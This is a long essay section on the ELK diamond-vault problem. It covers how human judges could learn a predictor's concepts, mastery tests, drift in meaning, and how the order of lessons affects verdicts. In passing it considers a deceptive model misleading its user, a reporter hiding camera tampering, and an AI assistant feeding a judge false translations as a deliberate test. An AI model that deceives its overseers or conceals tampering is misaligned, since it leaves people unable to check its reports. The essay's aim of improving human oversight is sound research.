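In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and incorrect answers, and also asked the model, Gemma, what the words meant. They then replaced each word in the prompt with Gemma's explanation of it and measured how much of the intended change in behavior remained. On average, the new words produced 92% of the change in the training examples. Long explanations, which another model summarized from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, produced 83%, and Gemma's first synonym produced 25%.

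Some of the synonyms worked for no reason a person could see. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini, a stronger Google model, also gave much shorter answers. The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*. Someone who memorizes its effect can predict and even control Gemma's behavior, but hasn't learned why the word has that effect or what else it might do.

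Longer explanations can mislead in a different way, because one that makes the model behave as expected may still teach a person the wrong concept. For example, the explanation of the word for incorrect answers was an instruction to reply with a random word, a string of characters or a refusal. It made Gemma's answers even more incorrect than the training examples, producing 127% of the intended change. But a person who learned the word from this explanation would expect gibberish, not a clear but false answer.

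### A model as a tutor

A learner taught with puzzles has to find the pattern alone. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should do the teaching. In *agentic interpretability*, the model tracks what the user knows and uses this over a long conversation to help her understand the model better. They imagine a chess tutor that notices a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complicated positional play. The tutor names a new concept, designs puzzles just beyond her ability, and answers her questions.

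A tutor like this could teach a learner to translate, because she can ask how the new idea differs from one she already has. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on a cooperative model. They think researchers may do better to inspect a model's internals directly in high-stakes safety work where the model might deceive its user.

They also warn that these lessons will be difficult to evaluate, because the learner's replies shape the lesson and two people who start with the same question may be taught different things. Language models can stand in for the human learner to some extent, but a model's understanding is uncertain evidence of a person's. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which designs models of data for AI agents to read, tests readability on language models and leaves open how well its scores reflect readability for humans. For the vault, someone other than the tutor should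 write and grade the test questions, and the people tested should be those who will actually judge.

### Could one person know enough?

A model may have too many concepts for a person to learn, even with a perfect tutor. A single layer of AlphaZero's network produces 16,384 numbers for each chess position, but a world champion studied only three or four patterns in them. Philosophers have raised a related objection to *full-information accounts*, which say that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Railton's account, which he illustrates with a thirsty traveler, is one example.

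Norlin (1995) explains in a review that a fully informed person must not only know the facts but also imagine how her various possible lives would go. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes this ideal as a bird's-eye view that takes in every point of view the person would have in those lives, and she argues against it. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is unworkable. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations the account removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, a woman may love life in her village partly because she has never known another. If she had vividly experienced a hundred other lives, she could no longer see the village the same way.

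The objection is much weaker for Question 1, about the camera. Learning how the memory works doesn't stop an engineer from learning how the lens works, and both facts look the same whatever life someone has lived. The objection is stronger for Question 2 when the owner cares about the stone because it was her grandmother's, since a judge who thinks of everything as atoms may stop caring about heirlooms.

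Defenders of full information have replied to parts of the objection. Rosati argued that a fully informed self may lack authority over the actual person, because the full-information account identifies that person with her present motives and ignores her ideals. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that the person's ideals can count among those motives. Similarly, the judge in the vault could adopt the standards the owner applies to her own words, such as whose corrections she accepts.

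Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, limits what a person's informed self can reasonably want for her to what it could reliably convey to her. That limit seems sensible for advice but would be a poor rule for facts, because the screen would still be showing the owner a false picture even if the team couldn't convey to her how thieves had hacked the camera.

Neither reply makes the predictor any smaller. A better reply is that the judge needs only the concepts that bear on the question, just as a doctor can diagnose a broken arm without knowing all of medicine. But the team has to decide which ones those are before anyone understands them all. It could compare last night's run of the predictor with ordinary nights and teach the judge the variables that behaved differently. This would miss tampering that happens every night, so the team also needs comparison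 nights from a vault it has built and controlled itself. It shouldn't stop teaching just because the judge's verdict has stopped changing, since the next lesson might be the one about transistors, which could change the verdict again.

### Teams and AI assistants

Kim and colleagues say that much of what a model knows may be beyond any one person's capacity. Scientists already handle such problems by working together, and the schema doesn't require the judge to be one person. But a team can have all the relevant facts without knowing the answer. Suppose one engineer knows that a certain motor flips a memory cell, and another knows that flipping the cell freezes the picture. Unless they talk, neither will suspect that the motor can freeze the picture.

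The examiners should therefore test the team as a unit, with the same people and procedures it will use for real verdicts. Handing results from one person to the next also introduces errors. If an answer depends on five handoffs, each independently accurate 95% of the time, all five will be accurate only about 77% of the time.

The problem is harder when the judge uses an AI assistant. If the assistant searches records or does arithmetic that she can check, it resembles a calculator, and using it is no reason to disqualify her. But if it tells her that N3 is the diamond and she repeats this, the assistant has done the translating. Her endorsement then adds nothing to the assistant's answer, and the assistant's honesty needs testing as much as the reporter's.

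The team can test how much she relies on the assistant by having it give her some false translations during the exam, such as swapping N2 and N3. A judge who understands the variables should notice that the translation no longer fits what she has seen in the room. If she accepts the swap, the team shouldn't count her as the judge, however well she and the assistant score together when its translations are correct.

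### A mastery test

The team can now write an exam. The numbers below are a reasonable starting point, but a team guarding something more valuable than a diamond should set stricter requirements.

| Ability | Task | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | For 100 unseen nights, forecast the video and a random selection of the predictor's other variables | Matches the predictor on at least 95 nights, and no variable accounts for repeated misses |
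| Applying | For each concept, solve 20 new cases, such as a vault with a second camera | At least 10 correct, if untaught people get about a quarter right, and a better score than people who spent as long studying random cases |
| Translating: staged cases | Say in the owner's words what happened in 59 staged cases of tampering, mixed with as many honest mornings | All 118 correct, with no AI help on what the variables mean |
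| Translating: unlabeled nets | Explain the variables of several small nets that the examiners built, some with no human counterpart | Finds every match, and says "no match" where there is none |

On the applying test, someone who gets a quarter of the cases right without teaching would get at least ten of 20 right only about 1.4% of the time. The number of tampering cases, 59, comes from a similar calculation, since a judge who misses 5% of such cases has slightly less than a 5% chance of getting all 59 right. These odds apply only to tampering like that which the examiners thought to stage. The test includes honest mornings to catch a judge who always answers that there has been a theft.

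Different judges can take different parts of the exam. The camera engineers need to pass all of it for the variables between the lens and the screen. The owner's family needs to pass only the translation part, and only for the rebuilding. They could pass it by explaining in their own words what happens to the stone at night and distinguishing that from a theft and from a night when nothing happens.

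The examiners should test whether the family understands the rebuilding, and let the family decide whether the rebuilt stone is the diamond the owner put there. The exam leaves out that second question because an examiner who required either a "yes" or a "no" would be choosing the verdict in advance.

If nobody on the team passes the test on the variables that changed last night, they have no qualified judge. The team should tell the owner that nobody can endorse an answer yet, even if the reporter has given one with complete confidence.

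## Checking that the learner still answers the original question

A judge can pass the whole mastery test and still answer the wrong question. Suppose that after a year of studying the predictor's variables, she now uses "the diamond I put there" for any stone on the pedestal with the right arrangement of atoms. She can tell the examiners that a thief swapped the owner's stone for a perfect copy. But if the owner then asks Question 2, whether this is the diamond she put there, the judge says "yes" because the copy fits the judge's new meaning of the phrase.

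Christiano and colleagues saw this danger in adopting a net that keeps its familiar labels but changes what they stand for. A judge whose new concepts include nothing that corresponds to diamonds at least knows that she can't answer, but if the meaning of her word "diamond" has shifted, she gives a confident answer that sounds like the one the owner wanted.

Still, learning is supposed to change some verdicts. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* distinguishes two things that the word "tree" could stand for. One is the procedure a person uses to sort trees from other objects, which a good fake can fool. The other is the concept she would reach through learning that she endorses, such as studying a biology textbook. If she finds out that the tree in a hotel lobby is plastic and stops calling it a tree, she has corrected her answer to the original question, because she was always trying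 to pick out real trees. But according to the post, this kind of learning may never settle on a stable concept, or may settle on something other than trees. An evaluator therefore has to check whether a new verdict corrects the learner's earlier answer or answers a different question.

### Miasma, an old ship and a strawberry

Although Christiano and colleagues set border cases aside, they discuss several to show what they hope a reporter would do.

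In one example, an AI knows that viruses cause the flu, while its overseers blame miasma. Ten guests fall ill after a party. If miasma is the overseers' only explanation for such clusters, the AI should say that miasma was present, because the word should refer to whatever real cause produces the clusters and lets people make confident judgments about miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the AI should say that miasma was not present, because poisoning produces the same pattern only by coincidence. The authors add that the boundaries are fuzzy here.

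But "yes" is an incomplete answer. Someone who knows about viruses can tell the overseers that the usual cause of such clusters was at the party. But if the overseers hear only "yes, miasma", they may keep using perfume to prevent the flu. A fuller answer is that something passed from guest to guest, and it wasn't bad air.

The ship of Theseus is an old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one by one. Christiano and colleagues approach it through an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields. If nobody has touched a chair and the AI's overseer asks whether it is the one he sat on a minute ago, the AI should say yes. In the human picture of the world, the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 because it is the same chair.

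They care about why the ship still looks the same, and not much about whether it is the same ship. It looks the same because the people repairing it chose similar planks. A person who had learned to think in fields could therefore still answer the question about the chair, and could tell the ship's owner what the repairers did without settling whether it is the same ship.

Suppose an AI makes a strawberry from scratch and puts it on a plate. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a reporter to report whether it is really a strawberry, since it is unclear which patterns of atoms count as one. They suggest asking how it got there. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier strawberry, and so on back to a plant that was alive before the AI did anything strange. The manufactured one has no such history. If people couldn't understand how the AI made it, the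 reporter might report only that something beyond their understanding happened, but that would be enough to rule out an ordinary origin.

They treat human behavior similarly. Suppose a tiny machine has replaced part of Bob's brain and makes him say that Paris is the capital of France. It would be plainly wrong to report that he gave this answer because he learned it in school.

Asking about history also helps in the vault case, because the nightly rebuilding breaks the diamond's ordinary history whatever anyone calls the result. But the owner may also need to know whether the word itself still applies, for example because her insurance policy uses it. Questions about history are also made of words, so lessons can change what those questions mean.

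### Mass, planets and living things

Scientists and children change their concepts without help from an AI, and their cases show how much of an earlier question someone with the new concepts can still answer.

Hartry Field's example in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) is Newton's word "mass". The theory of relativity has two quantities that resemble it. *Rest mass* is the same for every observer, while *relativistic mass* increases with a body's speed. Newton's theory implies that a body's mass is the same for every observer, which is true only of rest mass, and that its momentum equals its mass times its velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. Field concluded that there is no fact about which quantity Newton was referring to. The word partially referred to each, so a sentence of Newton's that uses it is true if true on both readings, false if false on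 both, and otherwise neither.

For example, a proton moving at 60% of the speed of light has a relativistic mass 25% greater than its rest mass. If a Newtonian asks whether the proton gained mass by speeding up, a modern physicist can't give a plain yes or no, because its relativistic mass increased and its rest mass didn't. But if he asks whether a cannonball has more mass than the musket ball lying beside it, the answer is yes for both kinds of mass. Physicists today usually use "mass" to mean rest mass, but that convention doesn't show that Newton meant rest mass.

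Field's method also works for Question 2. "The diamond I put there" can mean certain atoms, on a strict reading, or whatever stone best continues the old one, on a looser reading. If nobody has touched the diamond, the answer is yes on both readings. If a thief has swapped it for a perfect copy, the answer is no on both, because the stolen stone still exists somewhere else. The two readings give different answers only in the rebuilding case.

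The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn was interested in changes that affect several related words at once. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he asks what people should have said when they first met an animal that lays eggs and suckles its young. Their categories did not settle whether it was a mammal. With revised categories, they could answer "yes", he writes, "but to a slightly altered question", because being a mammal is no longer what it was.

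Sometimes the later speaker can recover the earlier question with a small change in wording. According to Kuhn, chemists in 1750 thought being liquid was essential to being water, so for them a bucket of ice contained no water. "H2O" also covers ice and steam, but a modern chemist can still answer the older question by checking whether the bucket contains *liquid* H2O.

Ptolemaic astronomers counted the sun and the moon as planets but not the earth, while Copernicans counted the earth but not the sun or the moon. In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) argues that the Copernican statement "planets travel around the sun" therefore can't be expressed in Ptolemaic terms. A Copernican can still learn the older system and use its terms to answer a Ptolemaic question, for instance by saying that the moon circles the earth but the sun does not. In Kuhn's phrase, this kind of learning produces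 "bilinguals, not translators", and a bilingual must always remember which language the conversation is in.

Kuhn borrows a simpler example from the linguist John Lyons. French divides up floor coverings differently from English, so no single French sentence is true in exactly the situations where "the cat sat on the mat" is true. Yet for any particular cat on any particular mat, some French sentence is an adequate translation. The judge usually has this easier task of translating for a particular case, because the owner is asking about one diamond on one morning.

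Wang (2002), in *Taxonomy, truth-value gaps and incommensurability*, argues that Kuhn's notion of untranslatability is poorly defined, and rebuilds his account with a theory of sentences that are neither true nor false. This brings the account closer to Field's treatment of "mass". McDowell (2025) reads Kuhn as more concerned with practice. On this reading, understanding an old scientific vocabulary requires recognizing the problems people developed it to solve. If the same is true of everyday words, the judge needs to know what the owner uses the phrase "the diamond" for, as well as which objects she has applied it to.

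Ordinary education can also change what a word means to someone. According to *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*, experts and novices may understand the same words in entirely different ways, particularly in mechanics.

The psychologist Susan Carey found related changes in children. In *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985), she argued that preschool children don't have the adult concept of a living thing. They often deny that plants are alive, and they don't clearly distinguish being dead from never having been alive. With Carol Smith and Marianne Wiser, she also argued that young children have a single concept for both weight and density. If such a child asks whether steel is heavier than wood, an older child has to find out whether the question is about the materials or about two particular pieces. If the younger child asks whether a tree is alive, the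 older one can say yes, but should add that a tree doesn't walk around or feel things as a dog does.

Researchers dispute how to interpret such answers. *Environmental judgment in early childhood* notes that much recent research challenges Jean Piaget's account of how children come to understand what is alive. A child who says that a tree isn't alive may lack the concept, or may have it and use the word differently. An evaluator faces the same uncertainty when a judge starts using "diamond" in a new way.

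### How values guide the choice

Some alignment researchers have argued that people extend their concepts to strange cases partly according to what they value. This would undermine one attraction of ELK, that a reporter seems to need only human concepts and not human values. It could learn the concepts from neutral questions, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and leave people to evaluate plans for themselves. But labels for neutral questions can't fully determine how a concept extends to new cases if that also depends on values.

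One of these researchers describes a paragliding event where it mattered whether pilots were licensed. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the local license. Nobody doubted the facts, but the organizers had several reasonable ways to treat the pilot, and they chose one based on their goals. If every earlier pilot had been both licensed and experienced, or neither, the earlier decisions would not have shown which feature mattered.

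As another example, suppose a machine rebuilds a diamond as its mirror image, down to the atoms. Its owner has lost nothing she cares about. If the machine does the same to a dog, the dog may look healthy but starve, because its body can't use the proteins and sugars in ordinary food. A reporter might have learned from its training cases that moving or turning an object makes no difference. To report correctly that mirroring harms a dog but not a diamond, it would need to have learned something about what people want from each.

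These examples support a weaker conclusion than the researchers draw. Whether the dog will be able to eat is a factual question, and a reporter could answer it without knowing anyone's values, but people need values to see that it is worth asking. Something about values can also be learned from neutral labels. If an owner keeps saying "yes" as her diamond moves around the pedestal, she doesn't care exactly where on it the diamond is.

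The argument has less force against the endorsement standard, because the judge is a person with her own values. But she may extend the owner's words according to values the owner doesn't share. For example, she might admire the AI's workmanship and count the rebuilt stone as the same diamond, while the owner cares only about the stone her grandmother touched.

### A reporter that enlarges its own training set

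The same researchers developed this worry into an argument about *automated ontology identification*, meaning any automatic method for finding a human concept in a predictor. They suppose that such a method exists and try to derive something unbelievable from it. The method takes a predictor and a set of easy cases that people have labeled correctly, and it returns a reporter that meets two requirements:

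- The reporter is cautious. It never says "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may say "no" when the true answer is "yes".
- The reporter generalizes. It says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. People label an easy set, such as the nights when the vault used only one of its actuators.
2. The method returns a reporter that says "yes" in a new case. Since the reporter is cautious, this answer is correct.
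3. The developers add the new case to the easy set.
4. They train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and apply the method to the larger set.
5. They combine the reporters by answering "yes" whenever any of them does. The combination is still cautious, so they can keep repeating the process.
6. Suppose they can always find a suitable predictor while any case remains outside the easy set. Then the process can stop only when they can answer every case correctly.

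"Every case" seems to include cases so strange that people would have to revise their concepts, and these revisions depend on values. But the developers started with a finite set of neutral labels and never added information about values. The researchers conclude that such a method is probably impossible, though they acknowledge that they have no formal proof and have not shown that the process ever reaches its end.

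In each round, a reporter could learn only that a diamond nobody has touched for one more night is still there. It would gain a new case every time without ever reaching the case of the rebuilt diamond.

Perfect caution is also hard to achieve. If each round had an independent 99% chance of adding no wrong label, the chance of adding none in 100 rounds would be about 37%. A reporter's own labels also add no new evidence about what people mean by a word, because they can only spell out what the original labels, the sensor data and the method's built-in assumptions already implied. The original question was whether these imply anything about the rebuilt diamond.

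A more useful reply is that some cases have no true answer. The argument begins with cases that have a clear answer, but its conclusion is surprising only if it also covers cases that don't. If the reporter may say "ambiguous" when an AI has taken a diamond apart and rebuilt it, the reporter doesn't need to know whether people would still call it the diamond. The vault's search procedure can keep the diamond safe by choosing a plan for which the answer is a plain "yes", so nobody has to settle the strange cases.

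The researchers answer that the reporter would still need to know people's values in order to know when to say "ambiguous". It should say so about a mirror-image dog, for example, but not about a dog that has turned around. This is a good objection if the reporter has to say "ambiguous" in exactly the right cases. A rougher rule may be enough for safety, in which the reporter says "ambiguous" after any kind of change that the labeled cases didn't include. Someone still has to decide which changes are of the same kind, but the reporter can say "ambiguous" when in doubt. The drawback is that an owner whose vault rebuilds her diamond every night will hear "ambiguous" every morning, when she needs a more informative answer.

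### Testing for a changed question

An evaluator can run several tests of whether the judge still means the same thing by the question's words as the owner does. The evaluator has to prepare for them before the first lesson, while the two still agree on what the words mean.

One test uses *anchor cases*, invented cases with obvious verdicts that the judge and the owner agree on in advance. Each description includes all the relevant facts, so the judge can't change her verdict merely because she has learned more about what happened. After the lessons, she judges the anchor cases again, mixed in with new ones.

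| Question | Anchor case | Verdict | What a changed verdict would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the camera show the real room? | A working camera sends live pictures to the screen | Yes | She no longer counts any processed image as showing a room |
| 1 | The screen shows last week's footage, and the room happens to look the same | No | She counts any matching picture |
| 1 | The camera works, but it is pointed at a film of the room | No | She checks only the path from the lens to the screen |
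| 2. Is this the diamond I put there? | Nobody has touched the stone overnight | Yes | She thinks that nothing lasts from one moment to the next |
| 2 | A thief has taken the stone and left a perfect copy | No | She counts any stone with the right arrangement |
| 2 | The owner has moved the stone across the pedestal | Yes | She has made its position part of what it is |

The judge described at the start of this section would fail on the thief's copy. But a judge can pass even if the meaning has changed, because two meanings can agree on every familiar case. Before the rebuilding, nobody had reason to distinguish the strict reading of "the diamond I put there" from the looser one. The evaluator can't add the rebuilding as an anchor case, for the same reason that the mastery test required no verdict on it.

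The evaluator should therefore also ask the judge to restate her answer without using any words from the lessons. Someone who hasn't taken the lessons then reads the restated answer and says what it leads them to expect. If the judge writes only "It's the same diamond", the reader will expect that nothing happened to it overnight. The judge knows this is false, so she has to mention the rebuilding.

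Some answers depend on things the owner has no word for. F. P. Ramsey's method for eliminating new terms, which David Lewis took up in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, replaces each one with "something" and keeps what the theory says about that thing. The judge can say that the motor switches on something in the camera, and that the picture stays frozen while that something is on, without naming a state of the camera's memory. The owner doesn't learn what the something is, but she understands that she shouldn't trust the picture. This works only if "picture", "frozen" and the other words in the sentence have kept their old meanings, which the judge can show with anchor cases.

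If a verdict has changed, the evaluator should also find out whether the judge would have accepted the explanation before the lessons. The judge can't unlearn them, so the evaluator can ask the owner, or another untaught person who uses the words in the same way. If that person says "then I was wrong", the judge has probably corrected her answer to the original question, whereas "that isn't what I was asking" means she has probably answered a new one.

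The stand-in may also reject a good explanation because she can't follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* describes Kuhn's later view that new scientific sentences can be nonsensical in the older vocabulary. The evaluator should therefore give her the restated version and count her rejection only if she can say what follows from the explanation.

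The stand-in should not have taken any of the lessons, because a meaning can drift gradually without anyone objecting. The judge from a week ago might accept her current explanation even though the owner would not. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar risk when people hand decisions to slightly later versions of themselves, since small errors at each step could derail the whole process. If each of 20 lessons had an independent 1% chance of shifting the meaning of "diamond" unnoticed, the chance of at least one shift would be about 18%.

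Suppose the judge now answers "no" to Question 1. If her reason is that a device is feeding last week's footage to the screen, the owner will accept the correction at once. But the judge might say that no camera ever shows a real room, because a chip computes every picture from measurements of light. She would have to say "no" about the working camera too, so she would fail an anchor case. The owner would reply, "I only wanted to know whether a thief could be in the room without appearing on the screen."

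Before the lessons, the judge would have answered "yes" to Question 2 because she didn't know about the rebuilding. Suppose she now says "no" because the AI took the stone apart last night and made another from new atoms. That explanation needs no new vocabulary, and the owner may well agree that she was mistaken. If the judge instead says "no" because nothing ever stays the same, she fails the anchor case about the untouched stone.

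The judge might also say "yes" because the rebuilt stone is the best continuation of the old one. This answer fits every anchor case in the table, so the evaluator has to describe the rebuilding to the owner and ask whether the "yes" answers what she meant. She may say that it does, that she meant the stone her grandmother wore, or that she had never thought about it. In the last case, her earlier use of the words doesn't settle Question 2, and a judge who says "yes" is making a new decision about what the words will mean. The evaluator should record it as a decision and leave it to the owner.

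## Varying the learning path and deciding what disagreement means

If the owner's earlier use of "the diamond I put there" doesn't settle Question 2, a judge who answers it has to decide something new about what the words mean, and another judge may decide differently. Even judges who know the same facts may disagree because they learned them in a different order, or from different teachers or materials. *Path dependence* means that a judge's final verdict depends on her learning path as well as on what she has learned.

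Mark Wilson's "Predicate Meets Property" (1982) describes islanders who have never seen an airplane. When one flies over their island, they call it a bird. If they had first found one crashed in the jungle with people living in it, they would have called it a house. Either way, they would think they were using the word as they always had.

The islanders can disagree even when neither group is missing a fact. Suppose the group that says "bird" later finds people living in a wreck, and the group that says "house" later sees an airplane fly. Each group now knows what the other knows, but the first can keep calling the airplane a bird that people live in, and the second can keep calling it a house that flies. Both still call a sparrow a bird and a hut a house, so anchor cases would not reveal the difference.

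### Settling down in different places

Path dependence may persist even with further learning, as a simple model called a Pólya urn shows. An urn holds one ball marked "yes" and one marked "no". Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another with the same mark. Each draw represents a strange new case in which the judge must decide whether a rebuilt thing is still the same thing, and the added ball represents the precedent she sets.

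The first draw is "yes" with probability 1/2. If it is, two of the three balls now say "yes", so a second "yes" has probability 2/3, and a third has probability 3/4. The chance of three in a row is therefore

> 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

Three draws of "yes" have a probability of 1/4, as do three draws of "no". With three tosses of a fair coin, each probability would be only 1/8. Two "yes" draws and one "no" can come in three orders, each with a probability of 1/12, so their total probability is also 1/4. The same is true of one "yes" and two "no". After three draws, the judge is therefore equally likely to have said "yes" zero, one, two or three times. Likewise, after 100 draws, every number of "yes" draws from zero to 100 is equally likely.

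Yet the share of "yes" balls in any single urn stabilizes. If 79 of the first 100 draws are "yes", then 80 of the 102 balls, or 78.4%, are "yes". The next draw can only move that share to 78.6% or 77.7%. After 1,000 draws, there is about a 95% chance that the long-run share will be within about three percentage points of the current one. Two judges who start with the same two balls can become equally steady at different shares, but someone who watched only one of them might conclude that she had found the answer.

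The urn models how early luck affects later decisions, but not the effect of reordering a fixed set of lessons, since seven "yes" draws and three "no" draws leave the same balls in the urn in any order. The model also includes no correction from outside the urn. Suppose someone tosses a coin before each draw. On heads, she skips the draw, checks the room, finds that the true answer is "no", and adds a "no" ball. The share of "yes" balls then falls toward zero in every urn, averaging about 2% after 1,000 rounds. If she checks in only one round out of ten, the share still falls toward zero, but more slowly, averaging about 27% after 1,000 rounds.

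People can make such checks for Question 1 by visiting the vault and comparing the room with the screen. If they visited to check Question 2, they would learn only that a stone with the right cut and flaws is on the pedestal, which every judge already knows.

### Is there one state of knowing all the facts?

A critic of the 2021 ELK report argued that Christiano and colleagues had overlooked this problem. As the critic read them, they believe that in every case that matters, there is a judgment a human would make if she knew the facts, so the remaining work is to tell her the facts or predict what she would say. The critic argued that there is no single state of "knowing all the facts". Even in mildly interesting cases, she might reach different judgments depending on how people gave her the facts. The critic compared hoping to avoid this to asking for "the true model of the axioms", when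 many different mathematical structures can satisfy the same axioms.

One might try to average a person's judgments over all the ways of informing her. The critic thought this would work only where people converge on a few sensible answers. People sometimes have views about how they want to take in information and would call a simple average biased. If they don't converge at all, the AI should notice that they are not competent to judge and give their opinions little weight.

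A respondent writing on behalf of the report's authors said they want an AI that avoids *unambiguously* bad answers. If some way of revealing the facts would lead a human to defensibly agree with an answer, then the answer probably isn't unambiguously bad, and the AI may give it. The respondent added that ELK never requires the AI to judge how good an outcome is. Whether the diamond stayed in the room can also be ambiguous, but that is a fairly different situation. The respondent then asked for a concrete case in which human judgments vary and it would be catastrophic for the AI not to give the "correct" one.

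The critic took this as a request for cases where humans sometimes make catastrophic judgments, and said that such cases exist. If so, an answer isn't guaranteed to be good just because some humans agree with it, especially when an AI is searching for plans that push human judgment to its limits. Another participant thought path dependence was a real problem but reasonable to postpone, because ELK methods also fail in cases with little path dependence, and researchers can work on those first.

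The reply is convincing for Question 1 if "defensibly" rules out bad courses of lessons. Without that word, one misleading course in a thousand would make "yes" acceptable when the screen shows old footage. For Question 2, the reply's test allows both "yes" and "no". That does little harm if the owner only wants protection from thieves, but it doesn't help her if she has to write one of the two on an insurance form.

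### What order does to trained people

Philosophers have used the trolley problem to test whether experts like themselves are less likely to be swayed by the order in which they consider things. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In a version called Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing one person into the boxcar's path.

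In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave such stories to professional philosophers and others in different orders. The order affected the philosophers as much as it affected everyone else. People who read Push first tended to condemn it and then judge Switch just as harshly. People who read Switch first tended to accept it but still condemn Push.

After all the philosophers had read all the stories, they said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine is often used to justify treating the two stories differently. Schwitzgebel reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when the order of two pairs of stories favored treating the stories in each pair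 differently, compared with 28% when the order favored treating them alike. Among those with a doctorate and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) repeated the test with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They added a story called Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor and drops one person into the boxcar's path. Each participant read Switch and either Push or Drop. The table combines results from both studies.

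| Who gave which answer | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| 2012: philosophers who endorsed double effect | 62% | 46% |
| 2015: all participants who rated Push and Switch the same | 24% | 45% |
| 2015: all participants who rated Drop and Switch the same | 46% | 70% |
| 2015: professors specializing in ethics who rated their two stories the same | 26% | 56% |
| 2015: philosophers who endorsed double effect | 59% | 62% |

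Half the participants in the 2015 study were also told to consider other versions of each story and other ways of describing it, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order of the stories affected them just as much. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or who said they already had a stable opinion.

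Wording also affected participants' choices between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options gave the number of people who would "die", and 32% chose it when equivalent options gave the number who would "be saved".

These were short questionnaires about morality, so we can't infer from them how large the effect would be after a year of lessons about atoms. The last row of the table is also a failed replication, since the order of the stories in 2015 made no significant difference to whether philosophers endorsed double effect. Their general principles may be steadier than the 2012 study suggested, even though their verdicts on particular stories are not. There is some evidence that order effects occur even without lives at stake, as *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* (Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann,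 2023) reports them in dilemmas about objects, without emotional engagement.

An order effect isn't always an error. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post suggested that people who read Switch first may mainly notice that the bystander diverts a danger, while people who read Push first may mainly notice that he acts. Both features are real and could be relevant. In another comment, the philosopher Mike Otsuka quoted his 2008 article, in which he asked whether order effects had influenced his whole field. Many moral philosophers think it is permissible to divert the trolley even when the side track loops back toward the five, so that only the one person's body stops the trolley from reaching them. Otsuka wondered whether they think so because they first encountered this case alongside the ordinary switch case. When he presented a similar case to undergraduates after one like Push, most of those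 willing to answer said that turning the trolley was wrong.

Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the problem. They found no strong relationship between the order in which authors presented the cases and the views those authors reached.

### Three lessons in six orders

Suppose that the team trains judges for the vault with three lessons:

- *Atoms*: how the predictor tracks individual atoms, including the discovery that the stone on the pedestal has different ones every morning.
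- *Arrangements*: how the predictor tracks patterns of atoms, including the cut and flaws that stay the same from night to night.
- *Signals*: how a picture travels from the lens to the screen. The picture stays the same even though different bits of matter carry it at each stage.

A judge who starts with atoms learns to think of a thing as the matter it is made of. When she later learns about arrangements, she thinks of them as something a copy could share, so she answers "no" to Question 2. A judge who starts with arrangements or signals gets used to patterns that last while their material changes. She sees the new atoms as new material for the same diamond, so she answers "yes". These verdicts are hypothetical, but the trolley experiments found the same kind of effect.

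| Order of lessons | Question 1: Does the camera show the real room? | Question 2: Is this the diamond I put there? |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, arrangements, signals | Yes | No |
| Atoms, signals, arrangements | Yes | No |
| Arrangements, atoms, signals | Yes | Yes |
| Arrangements, signals, atoms | Yes | Yes |
| Signals, atoms, arrangements | Yes | Yes |
| Signals, arrangements, atoms | Yes | Yes |

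Whatever the order, each judge eventually learns to follow the signal from the lens to the screen, so all six give the same answer to Question 1. All six can also pass the mastery test and the anchor cases.

The team can't yet conclude that the order caused the split on Question 2. A person can take the lessons for the first time only once, so the team has to compare six different people, and two of them might have said "no" after any course. Even if the order made no difference, there would be a 1 in 15 chance that the two judges who say "no" were the two who started with atoms.

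The team should therefore assign several judges to each order at random. It would need about 80 judges in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the trolley study (24% versus 45%) at the usual 5% significance level. Training 160 people for a year is hardly practical, so the team could look for the effect with short courses first and save the long ones for orders that seem to affect judgments.

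The team can't test every order either, since ten lessons can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways. Changing the order of three lessons also would not reveal that a fourth is missing, such as one on the unknown property of transistors. The team should therefore vary the teachers and materials too, and have one group study the predictor without the prepared lessons.

### Finding out why they disagree

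Before combining the verdicts, the team should find out why the judges disagree. It can show each judge's explanation to judges who took the lessons in a different order. Their replies help show whether a judge lacks knowledge, which more teaching may fix, or reads the question differently. The owner's reply helps in the same way when an evaluator shows the owner an explanation.

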